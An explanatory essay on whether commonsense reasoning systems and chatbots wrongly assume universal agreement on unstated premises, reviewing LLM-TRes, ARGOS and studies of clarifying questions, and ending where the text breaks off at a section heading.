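# Do language models wrongly assume that everyone shares the same common sense, and how can disagreement about everyday beliefs be modelled?

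## What an unstated premise is, and what it means to assume everyone shares it

Commonsense reasoning relies on everyday knowledge that people leave unstated, such as that a dropped glass breaks or that shops close at night. People need it to follow a story or act on a short message. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, need something like it too, because almost every question a user types leaves out some background. Artificial intelligence researchers have tried since the 1950s to give machines this knowledge, and they have often treated it as the same for everyone.

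In *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense*, Cotnareanu, Roverato and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difficulty by asking whether a guest should bring a gift to a birthday party when the invitation doesn't mention gifts.

Suppose that Ruth and Owen both receive the invitation, and it doesn't mention gifts. Ruth believes that guests at a birthday party should bring a gift unless the host has asked them not to, so she answers yes. Owen believes that guests should bring a gift if the host has asked for gifts but otherwise need not, so he answers no. Both have reasoned correctly from their own beliefs. They would have agreed if the invitation had said "no presents, please" or included a wish list. Their beliefs lead to different answers only when the host hasn't said whether to bring gifts.

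### Premises that settle a question

A premise is a statement that an argument starts from. In the birthday question, the two stated premises are that the party is a birthday party and that the invitation doesn't mention gifts. Ruth's rule and Owen's rule are missing premises, which are background claims that an argument needs but does not state. *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* (2024), a survey of definitions, quotes the makers of ConceptNet, a large database of everyday facts, who observed that people typically leave this kind of background knowledge out of what they write. For example, it would seem odd for a birthday invitation to explain what a birthday is.

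A set of statements entails a conclusion if the conclusion must be true whenever all the statements are. A logic solver is a program that checks this mechanically, but the birthday question is small enough to check by hand. It involves four simple statements: this is a birthday party, the host has asked for gifts, the host has asked for no gifts, and the guest should bring a gift. Each can be true or false, so there are sixteen combinations. Ruth and Owen both assume that the invitation is all the host has said about gifts. This is also a missing premise, but once it is added, the premises settle the first three statements. Two combinations remain, one in which the guest should bring a gift and one in which the guest need not. Since both fit the premises, the premises entail neither answer, and the solver returns "unknown". Ruth's rule eliminates one of these combinations and Owen's eliminates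 the other.

Cotnareanu and colleagues write $S$ for the stated premises, $c$ for the statement in question and $L$ for a set of beliefs. With $\wedge$ for "and", $\vdash$ for "entails" and $\neg$ for "not", the situation is

$$S \wedge L_{\text{Ruth}} \vdash c \qquad \text{and} \qquad S \wedge L_{\text{Owen}} \vdash \neg c.$$

In his conclusion, Owen denies only that the guest should bring a gift, so he can still think that a gift would be welcome.

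In this literature, a true-or-false question is an abductive problem if the stated premises can settle it only when others are added. Elsewhere, "abduction" usually has another meaning. In philosophy, where the term goes back to Charles Sanders Peirce, it mostly means inference to the best explanation, in which the reasoner starts from a known fact and looks for what would explain it. For example, a host sees a guest arrive without a present and concludes that the guest forgot it. In the birthday question there is no observed fact to explain, and the reasoner has to find both the answer and the premises behind it.

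A belief profile is one person's whole set of everyday beliefs, or the part relevant to a question. Cotnareanu and colleagues define it formally by imagining that the person has marked every English sentence as known to be true, known to be false, or undecided. The party example needs only one or two of these sentences. They require a profile to contain no contradictions and to settle the question when combined with the stated premises. So a third guest who shrugs, or who first wants to know how close the friendship is, has no profile that counts for this question.

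### Why two people answer differently

Ruth and Owen disagree about a rule of conduct. Two people can also answer the birthday question differently for other reasons, and we cannot tell which reason applies from a yes or no alone.

One of them may have made a mistake. Someone who shares Ruth's rule might notice that the host has not asked for gifts, confuse this with the host asking for no gifts, and answer no. Once a friend points this out, they change their answer but not their everyday beliefs.

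People can also answer differently because they understand a word differently. One guest may take "should" to mean that arriving without a gift would be rude, while another takes it to mean that a gift would be a nice idea. They may then give different answers even if they agree about everything that happens at the party. The same can happen if they disagree about whether a bottle of wine counts as a gift. In the notation above, these guests have different statements in mind for $c$, before they apply any background beliefs.

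People can also differ in their beliefs about the facts. One guest may think that hosts who want no presents nearly always say so on the invitation, while another thinks that hosts who want presents nearly always drop a hint. If the host has said nothing about presents, these guests will reach opposite answers, even if both accept that a guest should bring a gift exactly when the host would like one. In principle, asking many hosts could settle this disagreement, but no such inquiry could settle a disagreement about norms. Two guests may agree about what the host wants, what the other guests will bring and how everyone will feel afterwards, and still disagree about whether a guest owes anybody a present.

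People disagree about common sense when they differ over facts or norms, but not when one of them makes a slip or they read the wording differently. Cotnareanu and colleagues explicitly exclude slips. They consider people who reason without error from sets of beliefs that are each defensible but incompatible with one another. Excluding different readings is harder to justify, because knowing what people ordinarily mean by "should" is arguably part of common sense. The practical reason for doing so is that clearer wording removes a difference of reading but not a difference of belief. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, want a similar separation in the tests researchers use to grade models. They argue that some of the variation in people's answers is noise, but that people may also "hold genuinely conflicting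 beliefs about what is self-evident".

### True, widely accepted, accepted by everyone

A program that answers yes to the birthday question has relied on something like Ruth's rule. Its designers might defend the rule by claiming that it is true, that most people accept it, or that everyone accepts it. The program's answer is the same in each case, but the claims need different evidence. We can check whether hot sauce is spicy by tasting it, and whether most people think so by asking a sample of them. The claim that everyone thinks so is false if even one competent person sincerely denies it, and fully establishing it would require asking the whole population.

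If everyone accepts a premise, then most people do, but the premise may still be false. Whole populations once believed that the sun goes round the earth. A premise may also be true even though few people believe it. Philosophers disagree about what it would mean for a norm such as Ruth's to be true, but a program can report that most people hold the norm without taking a side.

The universal-agreement assumption is that every reasonable person accepts a missing premise. Cotnareanu and colleagues attribute it to earlier systems, including one of their own, that use a language model to fill in what a logic solver lacks. They say these systems look for additional premises that settle the question and that "anybody would agree" are true. They write this as $\vdash L$, a notation logicians normally use for statements that can be proved without premises, so it would give a belief about presents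 the status of a logical truth.

The assumption does no harm for a great deal of everyday knowledge. Two of their examples are that white is a colour and that rabbits are animals, and nobody needs a survey before relying on either. The assumption fails when no set of additional premises both settles the question and is accepted by everyone, and the party looks like such a case. The word "reasonable" can hide this failure. If Ruth counts Owen as unreasonable because he came without a present, her rule still counts as universally accepted whatever Owen thinks, and the assumption can't be tested.

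Definitions of commonsense knowledge in AI differ on how many people share it. ConceptNet's developers described it as facts and understandings "possessed by most people", while *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a long survey of how to build knowledge bases, attributes it to "virtually all humans". *Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale* (Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues, 2022) describes the content of several large collections as assertions that almost all people agree on and that "are thus viewed as 'globally true'". The word "thus" marks an inference from what people accept to what is true. The paper mentions this as a limitation of the existing collections and sets out to gather assertions tied to particular cultures.

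### What a competent person knows, and what a community holds

How natural it seems to expect everyone to agree depends on how one defines common sense. In AI, the usual account goes back to "Programs with Common Sense" (1959) by John McCarthy, one of the founders of the field. McCarthy proposed a program, the "advice taker", that would reason from sentences in a formal language. He described common sense as an ability, which a program has if it deduces for itself "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what people tell it and what it already knows. In his example, a man at his desk wants to get to the airport, and the program would conclude that he should walk to his car. McCarthy thought that a machine about as competent as a human at finding its way around would already have almost all the necessary premises in memory.

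Later writers in this tradition described what such a memory would contain. *Episodic Reasoning for Vision-Based Human Action Recognition*, a paper on recognising human actions in video, quotes Douglas Lenat, who led Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge by hand. Lenat defined common sense as what the writer of an encyclopedia can assume any reader already knows, for instance that an object cannot be in two places at once.

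The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected to the airport example as soon as McCarthy presented it. He said the conclusion could not possibly follow, since it might be cheaper to call a taxi, or the man might cancel his flight. McCarthy replied that he intended the logic to be faultless, although nobody could guarantee the premises. Ruth and Owen are in a similar position, because their deductions are valid but their background beliefs are open to doubt. But Bar-Hillel and McCarthy were debating how many premises such a machine would need and how it would pick out the relevant ones. They did not discuss whether two competent travellers might start from different premises.

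Another account, from anthropology, treats common sense as what a community holds in common. Geertz (1994), in *El sentido común como sistema cultural*, the Spanish edition of his 1975 essay "Common Sense as a Cultural System", uses rain as an example. Nobody who is thinking straight doubts that rain wets people, but some people doubt that one should take shelter from it, because they believe that braving the elements is good for the character. People ordinarily talk as if both the fact and the advice were plain lessons of experience. Geertz argues that common sense gets its authority in this way, because the people who hold it deny that it is a theory. He saw it as an interpretation of experience that has a history, that people can question and teach, and that can differ dramatically from one people to another.

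His main example comes from E. E. Evans-Pritchard's fieldwork among the Zande of central Africa. A boy stumbled on a tree root, and the cut festered. He blamed witchcraft, but Evans-Pritchard told him he had been careless. The boy answered that he had been watching where he went, that he would have seen the root if nobody had bewitched him, and that cuts normally heal quickly, whereas this one had not. He reasoned much as Ruth does, by combining the facts of the case with background beliefs that the people around him took for granted. The example also shows that a community's agreement on a belief does not make it true, since cuts fester because of infection. Tolerance is easier to justify in the birthday party example, because Ruth and Owen differ over a norm and either rule is defensible.

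The two accounts treat dissenters differently. If common sense is what any competent person knows, then competent people agree on it by definition, and anyone who rejects a commonsense premise shows a lack of competence. If it is what a community holds, whether communities agree is a question of fact, and they may well agree about rabbits but not about presents. *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (2022), on language technology for different cultures, takes roughly this second view. It describes parts of common sense as fairly universal, while social and moral parts, such as how and why marriage rituals are performed, vary. *Machine Knowledge* instead uses "commonsense" only for what virtually everyone accepts, and puts behaviour customary within one large group under "socio-cultural knowledge", which is probably where birthday presents belong.

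Geertz's account still allows the assumption that members of one community share their common sense, but Ruth and Owen could belong to the same community and even be brother and sister. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting adopt the communal view, on which a person has common sense only if their beliefs match what their community holds collectively, but they measure how closely each person's beliefs match. They object to tests with a single correct answer because such tests treat human common sense as the same for everyone. Cotnareanu and colleagues also consider individuals. They propose taking individual people's belief profiles and calculating what share of them would, when each is added to the stated premises, entail that the guest should bring a gift.

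## How reasoning systems take missing premises from a language model

Cotnareanu and colleagues criticise two earlier systems for assuming universal agreement: LLM-TRes, from 2024, and ARGOS, which four of the same researchers published in January 2026. The algorithms differ a good deal, and the assumption enters them at different points.

### Why a solver answers "unknown"

A logic solver has no access to the meanings of words, so a language model first translates the question into symbols. The solver can then test a statement without listing every combination. It adds the statement's denial to the premises and looks for a contradiction, which would prove the statement true. It then replaces the denial with the statement itself, and a contradiction would prove the statement false. If neither check finds a contradiction, the premises fit both answers and the solver returns "unknown", as in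 the birthday question.

Even a small missing premise can leave a solver unable to answer. A premise about NBA players doesn't help with a question about professional basketball players, because the solver treats the two as unrelated symbols until another premise links them. *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues, 2026), which introduced ARGOS, gives an example from a children's reading worksheet. The passage describes how animals get through the winter, including the arctic fox, whose brown summer coat turns white in winter. The reader has to judge whether the coat turns white because white absorbs the sun and is warmer. Nothing in the passage connects white fur with sunlight, so the solver can accept the statement or its denial without contradiction. Most people would supply the missing premise that white surfaces reflect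 light.

The same researchers tested SAT-LM, a 2023 system in which the model only translates and the solver does all the reasoning. On six true-or-false tests that leave some background out, it got between 35% and 53% of the answers right, which is no better than guessing.

### How LLM-TRes scores a proof

Toroghi, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable, Debuggable, and Repairable Commonsense Logical Reasoning via LLM-based Theory Resolution*, use a language model to fill such gaps during the proof. Their system, LLM-TRes, assumes that the statement to be proved is false and works backwards towards a contradiction. In ordinary resolution, the standard method for this, a program can cancel a statement only against its exact negation, such as "spicy" against "not spicy". Theory resolution, which Mark Stickel introduced in 1985, also lets the program cancel two statements if a separate procedure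 finds that they cannot both be true. LLM-TRes uses a language model as that procedure. If the model classifies a dish with "a kick to it" as spicy, then "has a kick to it" cancels "not spicy".

The model doesn't simply allow or forbid such a step. It gives the step a score between 0 and 1, which is the probability it assigns to one phrase entailing the other. Toroghi and colleagues used BART-large for this, a small model that had learned from sentence pairs in which people had marked whether the first entails the second. A step that applies a stated rule in matching words scores 1. The score of a whole proof is the product of the scores of its steps:

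$$\rho(\text{proof}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n.$$

LLM-TRes always extends the unfinished proof with the highest score and breaks ties by choosing the shorter one. For a true-or-false question, it looks for proofs of the statement and its negation, and answers according to the better proof. For a multiple-choice question, it looks for the best proof of each option and picks the option whose proof scores highest. One question describes a crowd getting denser and asks whether a father then gave his son some money or took his hand. The best proof scored 0.005 for the money and 0.883 for the hand.

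In the main example for LLM-TRes, a user asks for "a seafood recipe with a kick to it" and the system must choose between garlic shrimp and Cajun catfish stew. To recommend a dish, it has to prove that the dish is seafood and has a kick. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the language model gives 0.9 to shrimp being seafood and 0.5 to garlic having a kick, so the shrimp scores 0.45. It gives 0.9 to Cajun food having a kick but only 0.4 to catfish being seafood, so the stew scores 0.36 and LLM-TRes recommends the shrimp.

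Toroghi and colleagues count the low score for catfish as a mistake by the model. They correct it by adding what they call a repair axiom:

$$\forall y\; \text{catfish}(y) \Rightarrow \text{seafood}(y).$$

In words, all catfish is seafood. Toroghi and colleagues give a repair axiom a score of 1 by definition and assume that any score from the model is below 1. From this they prove briefly that the correction always works. Replacing a step that scored $p$ with one that scores 1, and leaving the rest of the argument unchanged, multiplies the total by $1/p$, which is more than 1. With the invented numbers, the stew's score rises from 0.36 to 0.9 and passes the shrimp's. They acknowledge that someone with expert judgment has to decide which step was wrong.

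### Is catfish seafood?

Dictionaries differ on whether seafood includes freshwater fish. Wordnik, a website that collects entries from several dictionaries, lists the American Heritage definition, "Edible fish or shellfish from the sea", next to one from the word database WordNet that includes freshwater fish. The catfish that American farmers raise in freshwater ponds are therefore seafood only under the WordNet definition.

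Official usage of "seafood" is broader. The Federal Register of Legislative Instruments' *Primary Production and Processing Standard for Seafood* (2012), part of Australian food law, covers all edible aquatic animals except amphibians, mammals and reptiles. In the United States, *Specialized definitions* in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, explicitly mentions freshwater fish, and the USDA, the agriculture department, lists catfish as the country's sixth most popular seafood species. Some cooks use the word far more narrowly. CooksInfo's *Seafood*, an entry in an online food encyclopedia, quotes the 1988 English edition of *Larousse Gastronomique*, which reserves the term for shellfish and other small sea animals.

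So a middling score for catfish may fairly reflect how people talk. People differ here over how to use a word, whereas Ruth and Owen disagree about presents, but the repair axiom accounts for neither kind of difference. It holds for every dish and every later user, including one who wanted something from the sea and for whom neither recipe is quite right.

Some corrections should apply to every user. *LLM-Based Typed Hyperresolution for Commonsense Reasoning with Knowledge Bases* (Toroghi, Pesaranghader and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor that still multiplies scores but allows a step's score to be corrected to 1 or 0. In the paper's example, the language model scores "souvlaki" too low as a sign of Mediterranean food and wrongly classes a cuttlefish as a fish. A cuttlefish is a mollusc regardless of what users believe, so a score of 0 is correct for all of them. The method has no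 separate way to handle a case like catfish, where a correction suits some users and not others.

### Confidence, or the share of people who agree

Apart from repairs, LLM-TRes does not treat its missing premises as certain. A step that scores 0.6 counts for less than one that scores 0.9. Whether the scores also allow for disagreement depends on what they measure. If 0.6 is the model's confidence, we can test it by collecting many claims that scored 0.6 and checking whether about 60% of them are true. If it is the share of people who accept the claim, we have to ask people whether they accept it.

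An example from Toroghi and colleagues rules out both readings, at least for that case. The question is whether a certain Mersenne prime (a prime number that is one less than a power of two) is imaginary. The stated rules lead from Mersenne primes to primes, natural numbers, integers and real numbers, and then to "not imaginary". This proof scores 1. But LLM-TRes also finds a proof that the number *is* imaginary, which scores 0.923. This second proof goes from "not imaginary" to "complex", a step only the language model could have supplied, and then applies a stated rule that complex numbers are imaginary.

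LLM-TRes gives the right answer, that the number isn't imaginary, because the proof of that answer scores 1 and the proof of the opposite scores 0.923. But these scores can't both be probabilities. If there is a 0.923 probability that every step of a proof holds, its conclusion is at least that probable, and the opposite conclusion has a probability of at most 0.077. The scores can't be shares of people either, since 92% of people would have to accept that the number is imaginary while everyone accepts that it isn't. Cotnareanu and colleagues object that nobody has described what is random here, and conclude that the so-called probability is "more of a confidence-score". Even "confidence" is too strong a word if it means something one could check against a record of right and wrong answers.

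A model that learned from many people's labels might still produce scores that roughly match how many people agree. But even if every score were exactly the share of people who accept a step, multiplying the scores would be correct only if the beliefs were independent, meaning that people who accept one step are no more likely than others to accept the next. Everyday beliefs are rarely independent; for example, somebody who calls catfish seafood will probably say the same of trout.

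The birthday question shows how this can change the answer. Suppose sixty of a hundred guests believe both that a birthday is an occasion for presents and that guests should bring a present to any such occasion unless the host has asked them not to. Together these beliefs give Ruth's answer. The other forty hold neither belief and share Owen's rule. LLM-TRes would score the two-step proof of "yes" at $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$ and the one-step proof of "no" at 0.40, so it would answer no, although sixty of the hundred guests would say yes. When two beliefs each have 60% support, the share of people who hold both can be anything from 20%, if the two groups overlap as little as possible, to 60%, if the same people hold both, but the product is always 36%.

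Multiplying step scores also gives a lower score to a proof that spells out more of its steps. Seven steps that each score 0.9 multiply to about 0.48, even if everyone who accepts the first step also accepts the rest.

Picking the single best proof creates another problem, which would remain even if the score of each whole proof were the exact share of people who support it. Suppose thirty guests would bring a present because it is the custom, thirty because they like to see the host pleased, and forty would not bring one. "No" wins again, because the best proof of "yes" has the support of only thirty people and LLM-TRes never adds up the support from people who reach the same conclusion for different reasons.

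Toroghi and colleagues need the scores only to rank proofs, and the ranking was usually right on their tests. LLM-TRes answered 99% of 500 questions correctly on ProntoQA, a test about categories such as the Mersenne primes. On recipe requests it got 82% right, compared with 68% for the same small model scoring the recipes directly. But most ProntoQA rules work like definitions, which people rarely disagree about, and the recipe test has one correct dish for each request.

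### How ARGOS finds and accepts a rule

ARGOS uses the language model to choose rules and adds them to the premises without multiplying scores. The solver then treats the rules as true.

ARGOS first runs the solver on the stated premises. If the result is "unknown", it finds the backbone, the simple statements that the premises prove true or false. In the fox passage, the backbone includes the statement that the fox's coat turns white in winter. ARGOS takes one or two of these statements, starting with those about the people or things that come up most often, and prompts the model to complete a rule of the form "if these hold, then ...". The model can introduce something that isn't in the question, which LLM-TRes does not allow.

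The model then scores the proposed rule twice. To judge relevance, it sees the premises and has to say whether the rule is relevant to them. To judge common sense, it sees the rule alone and the question of whether it seems contradictory. ARGOS doesn't use the model's spoken answer but the weights behind it. If $w_{\text{no}}$ and $w_{\text{yes}}$ are the probabilities the model gives to "No" and "Yes" as the next word, the commonsense score is

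$$\frac{w_{\text{no}}}{w_{\text{no}} + w_{\text{yes}}}.$$

For CLUTRR, a test about family relationships, ARGOS instead prompts the language model to judge whether the rule seems true, and the score is the share of "Yes". If both scores are above 0.3, ARGOS adds the rule to the premises and runs the solver again.

Whenever the solver fails, ARGOS also uses self-consistency, which means asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. ARGOS asks five times and accepts the most common answer if the model's confidence meets a threshold, which starts at 1 and drops by 0.1 in each round. If ARGOS can't find another rule that passes both checks, it uses the answer from this vote.

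Cotnareanu and colleagues illustrate the search with the fox, omitting the vote to keep the example simple. In the first round, the model proposes that if the fox turns white in winter, it reflects the sun. In the second, it adds that if the fox reflects the sun, it doesn't absorb it. In the third, it adds that if a white fox doesn't absorb the sun, then white doesn't absorb the sun. The solver now finds that the worksheet statement is false, because the statement includes the claim that white absorbs the sun. The third rule is not a valid deduction, since it moves from one animal to a colour in general, but the search accepts a rule if it passes the two scores.

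Cotnareanu and colleagues define a proposition as commonsense "if it seems true to a large language model without any context". This definition makes ARGOS assume universal agreement, because one model's score decides whether a rule counts as common sense. Once a rule passes, ARGOS ignores its score and treats it like a premise that the user stated, even if it scored only 0.31. The threshold is also low, because a rule can pass even when the model gives more than twice as much weight to the rule being contradictory as to it not being contradictory.

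In the birthday question, the backbone would include that this is a birthday party, that the host has not asked for gifts, and that the host has not asked guests not to bring any. Ruth's rule combines the first and third facts and Owen's combines the first and second, so ARGOS could propose either. Neither rule seems contradictory, and both would probably pass. If the model proposes Ruth's rule first, the solver answers yes and the search ends, but if it proposes Owen's first, the answer is no. The order depends on how ARGOS ranks the backbone and what the model writes next, not on how many people hold each rule.

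### The proof that the choice of rules doesn't matter

In their Proposition 1, Cotnareanu and colleagues argue that the order should make no difference. Let $S$ be the stated premises, $c$ the statement in question, and $K$ the whole of common sense. Assume that $K$ and $S$ together contain no contradiction. The proposition is that if two selections from $K$ each settle whether $c$ is true when added to $S$, they settle it the same way.

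To prove it, suppose that they didn't. One selection, $K_1$, would then lead to yes and the other, $K_2$, to no. Put the two together. In classical logic, extra premises never remove a conclusion, so the combined set still leads to yes and also still leads to no:

$$S \wedge K_1 \wedge K_2 \vdash c \qquad \text{and} \qquad S \wedge K_1 \wedge K_2 \vdash \neg c.$$

That is a contradiction. $K_1$ and $K_2$ are both parts of $K$, so $K$ and $S$ together would also contain a contradiction, and we assumed that they don't. So the two selections must agree.

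The proof is valid, but its conclusion depends on its assumption. Ruth's beliefs and Owen's beliefs are each consistent with the invitation. If $K_1$ comes from Ruth and $K_2$ from Owen, combining them still gives a contradiction, but this no longer conflicts with anything we assumed, because no single consistent $K$ contains both rules. The proof therefore doesn't rule out either answer.

No other choice of $K$ solves the problem. If $K$ contains only the beliefs that everyone shares, it is consistent with the invitation, because it is part of Ruth's profile and hers is consistent, but it has no rule that settles the question. If $K$ contains everyone's beliefs, it includes both rules and contradicts itself. If $K$ is one person's profile, it is consistent and settles the question, but the answer is only that person's. The proposition is quite informative when applied to one person. As long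 as Ruth's beliefs are consistent, she can't reason her way to Owen's answer, whichever of them she cites.

ARGOS takes $K$ from a language model, whose statements may be inconsistent even with each other. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that such models have trouble with logical consistency. Common sense can also conflict with the stated premises. In one problem that ARGOS had trouble with, the premises are that Fido is a Bengal tiger or a cat, and that no cats are dogs. When prompted about Fido without any context, the model outputs that Fido is a dog. People make the same guess from the name, but they drop it when they learn that Fido is a tiger or a cat. In ARGOS, the guess would be a fixed rule that the solver cannot drop.

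### What the checks on ARGOS found

The researchers reviewed by hand 50 rules that ARGOS, using the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, had proposed for FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by people. With the threshold at 0.3, the commonsense score was on the correct side for 38 of the 50 rules (76%). Because the sample is so small, the true rate could be anywhere between about 63% and 86%. They also found that the scores are poorly calibrated in general, though ARGOS only needs them to fall on the right side of the threshold. Reviewing rules this way assumes that each one either is or isn't common sense. If a rule like Ruth's had been among the 50, a reviewer would have had to choose one label, and a different reviewer might have chosen the other.

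CLUTRR allows a stricter check because its family puzzles come from a known list of rules. Cotnareanu and colleagues restored the full list for each puzzle and found that none of the rules ARGOS had added changed the answer. In 65% of the puzzles, ARGOS with the small Llama model also found at least one new fact that the proof needed.

Kinship suits this kind of system because most of its rules follow from the meanings of the words. But one rule cited as necessary for CLUTRR is that if A is the mother of B, and B and C are sisters, then A is the mother of C. This is false for half-sisters who share only a father. A rule "never corrupts" a puzzle if it fits the puzzle's conventions, which may be simpler than real families.

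With the larger 70-billion-parameter Llama, ARGOS corrected 112 of self-consistency's wrong answers on CLUTRR, but also changed 35 right answers to wrong ones. If no added rule altered what the logic entails, these 35 errors presumably came from the votes, in which the model reads the new rules before it answers. When the vote was removed and the solver had to settle every question, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 76% to 72% on CLUTRR and from 81% to 59% on FOLIO. Many of ARGOS's correct answers on FOLIO therefore come from asking the model again with the added rules, rather than from a finished proof.

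The table gives their accuracy figures for the smaller Llama model. All six tests consist of true-or-false questions, and self-consistency here uses 20 runs.

| Test | Subject | Solver alone (SAT-LM) | LLM-TRes | Self-consistency | ARGOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | Hand-written logic problems | 43% | 63% | 71% | 81% |
| CLUTRR | Family relationships | 50% | 51% | 69% | 76% |
| ProntoQA | Categories | 50% | 83% | 95% | 97% |
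| CosmosQA | Everyday reading passages | 35% | 72% | 81% | 83% |
| e-SNLI | Pairs of short sentences | 49% | 51% | 96% | 96% |
| QUAIL | Reading passages, often vague | 53% | 60% | 68% | 82% |

(In the May 2026 comparison ARGOS has only 78% on FOLIO and 73% on QUAIL, the same as its scores here when the tests include badly translated questions.)

ARGOS gained most on QUAIL, whose passages Cotnareanu and colleagues describe as very vague, often because the web page they came from is missing. Each question has a single reference label, the one answer that the test counts as correct, and a higher score means that ARGOS matched this label more often. The score doesn't measure whether readers would have agreed on the answer, so the gain isn't clear evidence against the critics. ARGOS also has to answer true or false, and its developers list cases where the right answer is "maybe" among those it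 can't handle.

### Where the assumption does no harm

The assumption is harmless for premises such as that rabbits are animals. Suppose that a set of beliefs $L$ is part of everyone's profile, and that $L$ together with the stated premises entails $c$. People's other beliefs can't remove this conclusion, so everyone whose beliefs are consistent with the premises concludes $c$. A system that gets $L$ from one model therefore reaches the same answer as a survey of the whole population would. Cotnareanu and colleagues call the earlier approach "very valuable" where the concepts are uncontroversial, and give the example that hot sauce is spicy. The premise that white surfaces reflect light is probably another example.

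The defence also covers some questions on which people do disagree. If one guest brings a present out of custom and another brings one to please the host, a system that has only the premise about custom still gives the same yes-or-no answer as both guests. It gets the second guest's reason wrong, which matters if it has to explain the answer but doesn't change the answer itself.

Much of the testing used missing premises that hardly anyone would dispute. To create gaps in FOLIO, human annotators replaced a phrase with one that meant the same, such as "NBA player" with "pro basketball player", so that the missing premise was the link between the two. When the researchers switched off ARGOS's commonsense check and kept only the one for relevance, accuracy on FOLIO fell from 81% to 79%, a difference of about two questions out of 108. A drop that small is what one would expect if few of the proposed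 rules were contentious.

A stronger model would make fewer mistakes about cuttlefish and would probably do better than 76% on the hand-reviewed rules. It would not help with Ruth's rule, because ARGOS would still have to accept or reject it for everyone. Neither system checks whether people disagree about a premise, so a rule about birthday presents is scored the same way as a rule about white fur.

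## What language models do with unstated premises in conversation

Most people who want advice about a birthday party will type the question into a chatbot, without using a logic solver. The chatbot can first ask for more information, such as what guests in that circle of friends usually do. It can also state its assumption in the answer, as in "Assuming your friends normally exchange presents, yes." Or it can make the same assumption without saying so and answer "Yes, bring something small." Owen can easily reject the assumption only if the chatbot states it.

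Researchers have mostly studied requests that leave out something only the user knows, such as which phone they own or what they want a report to cover. Ruth's rule about presents is different because it is a belief about how people in general should behave. This research is therefore indirect evidence about common sense, but it does measure how often models ask about a missing premise, state the one they are assuming, or say nothing about it.

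### How often assistants check that they have understood

Linguists call the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two speakers share their common ground, and the process of establishing it grounding. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, compared how people and models do this. They took 100 written conversations from each of three collections, covering emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity. For each message by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave GPT-3.5 the preceding conversation and had it write a replacement. GPT-4 then labelled the human and generated messages for three acts: clarifying questions, which check what the other person meant; follow-up questions, which ask for more information; and plain acknowledgements such as "I see".

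The generated messages were on average 77.5% less likely to contain one of these acts. Even people rarely asked clarifying questions. Teachers asked them in 3.8% of messages and emotional supporters in 3.1%, while GPT-3.5 asked them in 0.6% of the lesson messages and none of the support messages.

Training seems to be part of the cause. Shaikh and colleagues trained an open model, Mistral 7B, and tested it at intervals. Learning from example conversations did not clearly change how closely its grounding matched people's, but preference training, in which a model learns to favour answers marked as better, made the match worse. In the preference data, 13.8% of the favoured answers contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones, so the data mildly discouraged asking.

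Simulated replies may not resemble what happens when people use these products, so *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) analyses conversation logs. Two of its three datasets, WildChat and Bing Chat, record people using OpenAI models. In the third, MultiWOZ, a person played the assistant. The researchers distinguished acts that move a conversation forward, acts that resolve an uncertainty, and acts that deal with a misunderstanding, such as "I meant JavaScript, not Python". They used GPT-4o-mini to label the acts and checked its labels against a small sample they had labelled by hand.

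The model assistants clarified in 2% of their turns and their users in 6%, which the researchers summarise as people clarifying three times as often as models. These figures don't show that a human assistant would have asked more, because users and assistants have different jobs, and the people who played assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of their turns. The difference in length is clearer, as the models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of turns and the human assistants did so in 5%. A long answer can partly replace a clarifying question by covering several readings of a request.

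Misunderstandings also tended to follow one another. In WildChat, a user's first turn had a 12% chance of dealing with a misunderstanding, but after one such turn, the next had a 30% chance. In Bing Chat, the chance rose from 8% to 32%. An early misunderstanding may cause later ones, but a difficult request would produce the same pattern even if it didn't.

The researchers used the WildChat logs to build RIFTS, a test of 1,740 opening requests, some of which call for the model to ask a question. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta asked no question for 96% of the requests that needed none, but asked a suitable one for only about 2% of the others. Whether a request "needs" a question is debatable. For example, RIFTS includes "What causes tailbone pain?" among those that do, but plenty of people would be content with a list of common causes. The labels came from a program that predicted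 how users would continue the conversation. Its predictions were only modestly better than chance, although the researchers kept just the cases where it was confident and correct.

### How good the silent guesses are

An unstated assumption does little harm if it is right. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models correctly guess a developer's unwritten requirements. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. They then left some of the requirements out of the instructions and checked whether the output met them anyway.

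In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They did best on format requirements, such as opening with a summary (70.7%), and worst on those that apply only under certain conditions, such as warning a traveller about the weather (22.9%). But Yang and colleagues kept a requirement if even one of three annotators thought it important. Some failures may therefore involve requirements whose absence most users wouldn't notice, so the 41.1% doesn't measure how well models guess what everybody wants.

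The guesses were also unstable. When the researchers varied which other requirements the instructions contained, performance on an unstated requirement varied more than twice as much as on a stated one. When a model was updated, 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20% in accuracy, almost double the rate for stated ones. Between its May and August 2024 versions, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce text that is easy to skim. Readers' tastes probably didn't change that much in three months. A default like this depends on how a company trained one version, so we can't treat it as a record of what people take for granted.

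Stating every requirement doesn't solve the problem either. The models followed a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time, but when 19 were stated together, the rate was 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Developers therefore have to leave some requirements unstated and rely on the model's defaults.

*AssumptionMiner* (2026) describes another approach, in which a model lists its assumptions alongside the code it writes so that a developer can revise them. Each of the 180 pieces of generated code inspected for the paper had at least two unreported choices behind it, with an average of 3.8.

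### Asking, stating and staying silent in current models

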